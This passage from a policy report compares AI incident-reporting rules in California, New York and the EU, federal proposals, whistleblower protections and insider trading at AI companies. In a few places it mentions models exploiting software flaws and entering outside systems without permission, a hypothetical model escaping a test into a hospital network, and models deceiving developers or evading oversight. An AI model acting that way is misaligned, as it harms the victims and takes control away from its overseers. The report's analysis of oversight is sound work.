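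The New York office also has more control over what it receives. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, while in California it only has to tell the state its chosen schedule. The office can write new reporting rules without new legislation, so it could consider asking companies, for example, how much of their research AI now does. It can also share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies. California's law lets officials share incident reports this way but doesn't mention the summaries.

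Large developers will have to pay the office's costs between them. They must also file a statement of who owns them and whom to contact, and the office can charge them $1,000 for each day the statement is missing.

### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can add equally capable models trained with less, according to its *General FAQ*. Under *Article 52* (European Commission), the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it. Companies plan very large training runs in advance, so the Commission should learn of a model well before anyone can buy it. But the notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so it can leave out most of what Belfield wanted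 companies to tell governments before training, such as the model's expected abilities and the plans for testing it.

*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (European Commission, 2025) turns this phrase into deadlines, which run from the day a company learns that its model was involved:

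- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, a company that follows the code would therefore have five days to report it.

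The code also asks for a model report, which the AI Office must normally receive by the time the company puts a model on the European market. The report contains all the test results that matter for judging the risk, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can see whether a reassuring score came from a crude test. The company must also explain how it has used the model to develop or monitor other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of AI. It should tell the AI Office about anything that changes the overall risk, such as the model's reasoning becoming harder for people to read. The company can redact the report only if national security law requires it. It can't redact trade secrets just to protect them, but the AI Office must keep them confidential.

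This is much more than California receives, and it includes part of what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. The European public sees far less, because the code asks companies to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out commercially sensitive information.

Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that don't must show some other adequate way of complying with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

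Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, fine companies and order them to withdraw models. It calls technical talks with companies "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and plans to use these powers when talks aren't enough. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

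*Article 101* (European Commission) allows fines high enough to worry a large company. One with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while a violation in California would cost it at most $1 million. A company that expected to gain a few weeks' lead by hiding something might see the Californian fine as a minor business expense.

### Whether Europe's rules cover in-house models

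OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". Andrš (2026) quotes this in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and argues that companies can't assume a model is outside the AI Act just because they never released it.

The argument depends on what counts as placing a model on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a model normally counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model used purely for internal processes is exempt if those processes are not essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. But the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) points out that this exception doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Any frontier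 model is likely to be in that category.

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, takes this to mean that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. A company could argue that a model it uses to write training code is being used for research. It could also argue that the model hasn't been put into service under the Act, because its staff use it in San Francisco and the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the Union.

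The exclusion for research fits a model that a small team is still testing, but it fits less well once thousands of employees have used the model every day for months to build and monitor products that Europeans buy. The Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to providing a product or service to others, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

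### A dangerous ability that has harmed nobody

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a company discovers in testing that an unreleased model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Nobody has used the model for this, and the company has no plans to release it. The company sent its latest summaries to California and New York on 28 February. It has also signed the EU code. It last updated the report on its best public model on 1 February.

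In California, the finding is not a critical safety incident, because nobody has been harmed and the model hasn't deceived anyone. Neither the 15-day nor the 24-hour deadline applies. The next summary of risks from internal use is due at the end of May, but the company might reasonably judge that its own employees are unlikely to make a virus, and so write little about this ability. A company that had made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, though it might be breaking its own published framework.

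New York defines an incident the same way, so this danger doesn't count as one there either, and the state's shorter 72-hour deadline doesn't apply. New York's office would get a similar summary at the end of May.

The European Commission should already know that the model exists, because the company had to notify it about the computing power. The finding isn't a serious incident under the code, and is hardly even a "near miss", which the code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The full test results are due only when the company puts the model on the market. Before then, the best chance of a report is the six-monthly update on the company's public model, due by 1 August. That update should describe in general terms how more advanced models may differ, but the company can skip it if the public model hasn't changed.

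| | Deadline for an incident report | When officials might hear | When the public would hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | None | End of May, perhaps in vague terms | On release, if ever |
| New York | None | End of May, perhaps in vague terms | On release, if ever |
| EU | None | By 1 August, or on release | On release, if a summary is necessary |

None of these laws would make the company warn vaccine makers or the firms that sell custom DNA. President Trump's voluntary framework wouldn't prompt a warning either, since its tests cover only cyber abilities. The public would learn nothing through these laws unless the company decided to release the model after all.

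In Europe, the result changes if the model has done something rather than shown that it could. Suppose it broke out of a test and got into a hospital's network, but the hospital noticed in time and no patient was harmed. If the AI Act covers the model, the company would have five days to report a serious breach. California and New York would still require a report only if the model had deceived its developer in the way their laws describe.

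### What other American law requires

No federal law specifically targets frontier developers, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to make it public if the behaviour hasn't exposed personal data, harmed consumers or affected investors. The company in the virus example could therefore stay silent under federal law too. But some general laws do apply to AI companies.

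Securities law protects investors by requiring companies that sell shares to the public to disclose material facts, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For an uncertain event, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would affect the company, much as Judge Hand did with the barge. This may explain why Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it might soon reach its threshold for dramatically faster progress. But a danger can be much smaller for investors than for everyone else. For example, a company might think it unlikely that anyone could trace an epidemic to its model and sue.

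The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The rule covers attacks that endanger the company's own systems and data. If one company's model breaks into another company's network, the rule therefore applies more clearly to the victim than to the developer.

A private company doesn't have to file these reports, even if it is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It must not defraud private buyers of its shares, but it can tell them things in confidence that it never tells the public. Companies such as Google and Microsoft already report to the SEC, and Anthropic will have to once its share registration takes effect. Even companies that report can often lawfully stay silent. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that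 under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, investors can sue over an omission only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

Consumer law has a similar limit but also applies to private companies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include hiding known security weaknesses while advertising a model as safe. This resembles Carson's duty not to deceive, but it does little about a model with no customers, which the company isn't advertising. The commission also usually can't fine a company for a first deception and can only order it to stop.

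All 50 states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data. If a model stole patients' records from a hospital, the patients would probably hear about it, though the notice might come from the hospital and not mention AI.

### The first year in California

SB 53 is meant to give legislators more information before they decide on stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma for legislators. If they act too early, they may lock a bad policy into law, and if they wait for evidence, people may be hurt before it arrives. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence so that governments can check it.

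Singer and colleagues write that since the law passed, risks that had been hypothetical have become documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. They conclude that California still needs to strengthen evaluators, make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The summer's break-ins support the point about incidents, since the public learned of them from the companies and a victim, not from the Office of Emergency Services.

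It is too early to say how well the confidential reports have worked. The office must publish anonymous totals each year from 1 January 2027. Even those may reveal little, because so few kinds of event count as incidents. A total of zero could mean that nothing went wrong, that companies missed incidents, or that the problems that occurred fell outside the definition.

The law has had one clear effect. Singer and colleagues report that it inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois. They think the law is a critical first step, but not everyone behind the study is detached. One of its writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI.

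### Proposals for new duties

Existing American laws require the least disclosure about how fast AI is speeding up research. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Its framework would give the federal government a closer view of this work while a task force under Jay Clayton decides how to deal with developers.

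Such a duty would cover knowledge that only the companies have, and it would apply even without a release or an accident. It would work best if the questions had numerical answers, as some on Charnock and colleagues' list do, and if every company had to calculate them in the same way. A general answer such as "We use AI extensively in research" would be true of every frontier developer, so it wouldn't help readers compare them.

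Members of Congress have put forward three larger plans. None is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how the government would learn about a danger:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would rely on the new regulator and its evaluations. It sets no binding federal safety standards.
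- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model, so they would have to satisfy officials first.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

In the virus example, requiring approval before release wouldn't by itself reveal the finding, because the company has no plans to release the model. Evaluators inside the company might see the result the same week. They would also reduce the government's dependence on what companies choose to write, which was the weakness of Anthropic's August risk report. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't start for 18 months. If Anthropic's models kept improving at their recent rate, they would gain about 43 points on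 its index in that time, roughly ten times the gap between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

Merken and Scarcella mention a narrower bill that would make companies report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. A rule like this could pass sooner than a bill creating a new regulator. It would cover a rogue agent that had not yet hurt anyone, but it might not cover a model that obediently answered dangerous questions in a test.

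None of the three larger plans would override stronger state laws. To avoid duplication, California and New York can let companies meet state incident rules by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. New York would still ask for a copy of each report.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the American government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, but courts let the government require some disclosures from businesses. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers who advertised "no recovery, no legal fees" to mention that clients who lost might still owe court costs. The information was factual and uncontroversial, and it kept customers from being misled.

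Forcing a company to state an opinion is harder to justify than forcing it to report facts. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of two California laws as probably unconstitutional. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses to assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required social media companies to tell the state how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech. An AI company could argue that a required report on catastrophic risk makes it take a position on a disputed question. Keeping the report confidential might not make the requirement lawful, because the court blocked the one in *NetChoice* even though those assessments went to state officials and not to the public.

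Supporters of reporting can answer that both those laws pressed companies to judge other people's lawful speech. SB 53 covers hazards such as cyberattacks and weapons, and it lets each developer choose its own methods and thresholds. A report that a model broke into a network on a certain date is much more like a drug company's report of a side effect than like an opinion about hate speech.

This answer works well for incidents and test results but less well for predictions, because the probability that a model will cause a disaster is partly a matter of judgement, and experts disagree about it widely. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by asking for the results of specified tests instead of the company's conclusions. That would also make the reports more useful, for the reasons Cotra gives when she asks companies to publish their evidence.

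### The cost to companies

Companies also object that the paperwork takes time away from safety work, and that an engineer trying to stop a rogue agent shouldn't have to spend the afternoon describing it to three governments in three formats. The cost is harder for a small company to bear. If complying with all three sets of rules took 20 people at $400,000 each, the total of $8 million a year would be 1.6% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, but 0.04% for one with $20 billion.

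The rules already limit the burden of reporting. In California and New York, developers with less than $500 million in revenue only have to report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, such as the languages they support and their intended uses. The EU code lets smaller companies write shorter model reports. All three let a company report what it knows about an incident and add the rest later, so the first report can be a few lines long. Large companies write most of these documents anyway.

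Duplicate reporting is a more reasonable complaint. One accident could fall under a 15-day deadline in California, a 72-hour deadline in New York and a five-day deadline in the EU, each with a different definition of what must be reported. Governments could agree on a common form and apply the strictest deadline everywhere. This would save companies work without keeping any information from officials.

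### Reports that nobody can use

An agency can receive a clear warning and fail to act on it effectively. Between 1992 and 2008, the SEC received six substantial complaints about the financier Bernard Madoff. Its staff investigated but did not uncover his fraud, partly because the investigators had too little experience. AI risk reports are harder to judge than trading records, and California's go to an agency best known for dealing with earthquakes and wildfires. The federal testing centre could not easily take over the work on its budget of $10 million a year.

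New York requires developers to fund the office that oversees them. Hiring is harder than funding, because AI companies can pay the same people much more. Agencies could borrow specialists from evaluators such as METR, or share staff with each other. They could also ask companies for less text and more numbers. An official with one spare day could learn more from a table showing how often each company's monitors missed a staged attack than from 300 pages on a company's approach to safety.

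An agency has little reason to hire experts before it has reports for them to read, and old reports can help investigators after an accident. A shortage of staff is therefore a better argument against keeping so much of the material secret than for delaying collection, as critics sometimes propose. If a company sends a weak safety test to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence and nobody there understands it, a fault that any researcher could have pointed out in a published test may go unnoticed until the model does harm.

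## What employees may reveal and may not profit from

A company's staff run the tests, read the logs and write the first drafts of its reports to governments. When a report leaves out something serious, they may be the only people who know. Whether they can tell anyone depends partly on the contracts they signed when they joined or left the company.

AI companies routinely make employees promise to keep company secrets. Some have also used non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise the company even if they reveal nothing confidential.

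### The dispute at OpenAI

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who proposed disclosure rules with Dean Ball later that year, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Quartz reported that he had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly. TechRepublic reported that Sam Altman was "embarrassed" by the terms and promised to change them. OpenAI then released most former employees from their promises.

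On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks of AI were not yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles:

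1. Companies will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by taking away shares or other benefits they have earned.
2. Current and former staff will have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
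4. Companies will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other channels have failed. The signatories agreed that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process, if one exists, and avoid revealing more than necessary. An employee with a grudge could still give up on the process after a week. A company could reduce this risk by promising an answer within a fixed time, such as three months, and asking staff to wait until then.

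Companies have since done more to allow criticism than to allow the disclosure of confidential information. In July 2024, Anthropic dropped non-disparagement clauses from its severance agreements, according to the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have also published whistleblowing policies, but neither policy fully protects an employee who goes to the press as a last resort.

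### What the law protects

| | Who has protection | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a similar colleague who can investigate |
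| California: general law | All employees | Any violation of the law, including SB 53 | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
| New York: general law | Employees and contractors | A violation of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A public body or a supervisor |
| EU: Whistleblowing Directive | People whose professional relationship with the company falls under EU law | Violations of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
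| Proposed federal act | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could allow theft | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a manager |

It isn't clear how many people SB 53 protects. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law's definition of who is covered could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors, but legislators removed that protection, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This is a serious gap, because companies often hire contractors to test their models.

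SB 53 helps employees who go to court. Under the text published by FindLaw, an employee has to show only that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a hundredth of the highest fine for other violations, so the main deterrent is the employee's own lawsuit.

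New York's legislators deleted the whistleblower section when they rewrote the RAISE Act, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The state's general whistleblower law still covers contractors and applies even if the danger threatens only one person, so a contractor in New York may have better protection than one in California.

Illinois passed a law similar to California's in July 2026, and it takes effect in January. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's anonymous reporting system as an improvement on California's, but both states require monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors. The more important difference is that Illinois will require independent audits every year from 2028, so an auditor might find a problem without an employee having to risk her job.

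In the EU, people who report violations of the AI Act have been protected from retaliation since 2 August 2026. They can write anonymously to the AI Office and answer its questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office should tell them within three months what it is doing about the report, or within six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. An engineer in San Francisco could also use the inbox, but she probably wouldn't be protected from retaliation, because her contract falls under California law.

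Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. Under the bill, employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double their lost pay, and no contract could take away these rights. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

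### What companies promise

For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute rated nine companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. None of the other five scored above 1. Google and Meta described much of their policies in a survey but have not published them in full.

Companies with similar average scores have quite different policies. OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, while Anthropic got zero for both. Anthropic got full marks for protecting people who report that the company has deceived evaluators, regulators or the public, but OpenAI scored only 2. Every company got zero for watching for retaliation in the year after an investigation. The institute gives zero when it finds no information, so some companies may do more than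 their scores suggest.

The index's expert panel was most critical of Meta, whose behaviour it thought contradicted its policy. Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, who wrote the memoir *Careless People*. An arbitrator barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta says she broke an agreement she signed when she left. Her book is mainly about social media, but the case could still discourage a Meta engineer from reporting a dangerous AI model. Meta also scored zero on whether it states that non-disparagement agreements can't prevent people from reporting safety problems.

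The index is less reliable as a record of how companies have treated whistleblowers, because it includes unproven allegations and misses disputes that never became public. One case it lists against Google ended when a judge dismissed the employee's claims.

### An employee who thinks a risk report is wrong

Suppose a Californian company states in a risk report that its best model gives amateurs little help with making a virus. An employee who ran the tests disagrees. The report describes an early trial in which the model made no difference, but omits a later one in which six of ten people completed a difficult step with the model's help, compared with one of ten without it. Her manager thinks the later trial was too small to include. He may be right, since a useless model would still appear to help at least this much about 3% of the time, but she has good reason to worry.

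She has promised to keep the company's secrets, and her colleagues speak freely because they trust each other to keep secrets. Her managers may also know something she doesn't. But the people who would suffer from an attack never agreed to her promise, and they have no other way to learn about the trial.

In his textbook *Business Ethics*, the philosopher Richard De George argued that employees may go public about a product that is likely to do serious harm once they have told their superior and tried the other channels inside the company. He thought they had a duty to do so only if they also had documents that would convince an impartial observer, and good reason to believe that going public would prevent the harm. On this view, loyalty affects whom an employee should tell first but doesn't require permanent silence. She might reasonably skip the internal steps if an attack seemed imminent,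 or if her managers were knowingly hiding evidence of the danger.

| Whom she tells | Her protection from retaliation |
|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected |
| The company's anonymous channel | Protected, but the company might guess who she is |
| California's attorney general | Protected if she has reasonable cause to believe that there is a catastrophic danger or that the report breaks the law |
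| A member of Congress | Unclear, though the federal bill would protect her |
| METR or another private evaluator | None under SB 53, though the company's own policy might protect her |
| A journalist | None under SB 53 |

The anonymous channel might not hide her identity, because only a few people know about the trial and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company from looking for the author.

An employee is safer reporting to the attorney general than to a journalist. Any employee can report that a company has made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, even if she doesn't work on safety. The company could defend its statement as reasonable and honest, but she would keep her protection if she had reasonable cause to think otherwise.

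But the attorney general might do nothing. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the office has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. The employee could then warn the public, but she would lose her legal protection. Legislators could give her a better option by also protecting reports to approved evaluators. METR, for example, could judge whether a trial with so few people meant anything, and it already handles confidential information from AI companies.

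AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that an employee may also have protection under securities law if the company has misled investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. She could therefore make money by reporting what she knows, though generally not by trading on it.

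### Betting on confidential knowledge

In early 2026, OpenAI told its staff that it had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, where people bet on events such as product launches. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired's report, notes that OpenAI has not named the employee or described the bets. Ben's Bites' *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket* reports that the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspected insider trades around OpenAI events. Some of these traders may have been lucky or heard public rumours.

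American law generally prohibits people from trading shares on important nonpublic information if doing so breaks a duty of trust. Knowing more than the other side does not by itself make a trade unlawful. The duty may be to shareholders, as when an executive sells shares in her own company before bad news, or to the source of the information. An Anthropic engineer who learned that the company was about to sign a very large chip contract could not lawfully buy the chip maker's shares.

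The ban on insider trading can extend to shares in companies other than the one the inside information is about. In 2024 a jury found a drug company's employee liable for buying options in a similar company after he learned that another firm was about to acquire his employer. By the same reasoning, an OpenAI employee who knew that an unreleased model could replace a competitor's software might break the law by betting against the competitor's shares.

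Prosecutors now apply similar rules to prediction markets. In May 2026 they charged a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with fraud and money laundering. CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* reports that he allegedly used an internal tool to see which people were among Google's top searches in 2025, then bet on the answers before Google published them. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

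The US attorney accused Spagnuolo of violating "the duties he owed to his employer", in a statement quoted by The Block's *US charges Google engineer with using internal search data*. On this theory, he mainly wronged Google rather than the people who bet against him. Google would not have misused anyone else's information by making the same bets itself. Polymarket's rules are stricter and now forbid trading by anyone who might have confidential information or could influence the result (Grantham-Philips, 2026).

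Markets themselves can also punish insiders. Kalshi, another prediction market, suspended a video editor for two years and fined him $20,000 over about $4,000 of bets on videos made by his employer, the YouTube star MrBeast, according to Fortune (2026).

Some people think insider bets are useful because they make prices more accurate. Henry Manne's *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966) made this argument about shares, and Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that prediction markets have claimed that insiders add a "signal". An employee who knew that a model had failed a safety test could bet that its release would be late, and the public could infer from the change in the odds that something might be wrong.

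If an employee bet that a release would be delayed because she knew something had gone wrong, the odds wouldn't reveal what it was, and she would have a reason to keep quiet until she had placed all her bets. Someone involved in the release could also delay it to win a bet. A protected report to a regulator would provide much more information without giving employees these incentives.

### When the company uses what it knows

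Companies have a better claim than their employees to profit from confidential knowledge, because they often paid to discover it. In February 1815, the New Orleans merchant Hector Organ learned that the War of 1812 was over before the news was public. He bought a large amount of tobacco, which rose in price by 30% to 50% when exports could resume. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), the Supreme Court held that a buyer did not have to share such news but could not mislead the seller.

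The legal scholar Anthony Kronman argued in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (1978) that people who work to learn a fact should be allowed to trade on it without disclosing it, because forcing them to disclose it would discourage research. The same argument supports trade secrets. He thought it didn't apply to someone who learns a fact by accident, because making them disclose it would discourage very little research. On Kronman's argument, an AI company that knows its next model is unusually good should be able to order more chips without telling the chip maker why.

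The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that people can also profit from information without creating anything useful. Suppose an AI company discovers on Monday that its model can break into a payment firm's systems. The company bets against the firm's shares, then announces the flaw on Friday. It makes $10 million, but other investors lose $10 million and the firm loses four days in which it could have started a repair. The company already has good reasons to improve its models, so society doesn't need to reward it with trading profits as well.

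In 2016, the security company MedSec took evidence of flaws in St. Jude Medical's heart devices to an investment firm, Muddy Waters, which bet against St. Jude's shares before publishing the claims. The shares fell by about 5% on the day of publication. St. Jude disputed the claims and sued, although the US medical regulator later confirmed a weakness in its equipment. MedSec argued that St. Jude would have ignored a private report. Even if that was true, patients learned about the danger before a fix was available, and MedSec's pay depended on the success of the bet. An AI company whose models find thousands of flaws could make such trades far more often, which is a good reason for it to rule them out publicly.

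AI companies can also use what they know to compete with their customers. Suppose a start-up builds a legal assistant on an AI company's model, and lawyers use it more every week. The AI company can see this growth before investors do, and could copy the product. In 2022 Amazon promised the European Commission that it would not use private data about independent sellers to benefit its competing retail business. AI companies could make a similar promise and keep individual customers' data away from the teams that design their products.

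It is harder to object when a company uses its own unreleased model to improve its products, as OpenAI's Codex team did with Astra. Other makers of coding tools were at a disadvantage because they had only OpenAI's public models, but OpenAI had paid to develop Astra. It would have wronged them if it had claimed to be selling them its best model. The advantage becomes more worrying as the gap between internal and public models grows, because a few AI companies could beat their own customers in one industry after another.

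Lobbying raises a similar problem. A company could ask for a compulsory safety test that its unreleased model already passes, knowing that its rivals will need another year. The test might still be a good idea, but legislators couldn't tell how much of the proposal was self-interest. They also can't rely on what companies say in public, since the AI Safety Index found that the reassuring public messages of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

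A company may argue for laws that suit it, but if its case depends on private evidence, it should show legislators that evidence, in confidence if necessary, as Byrne asked Anthropic to do.
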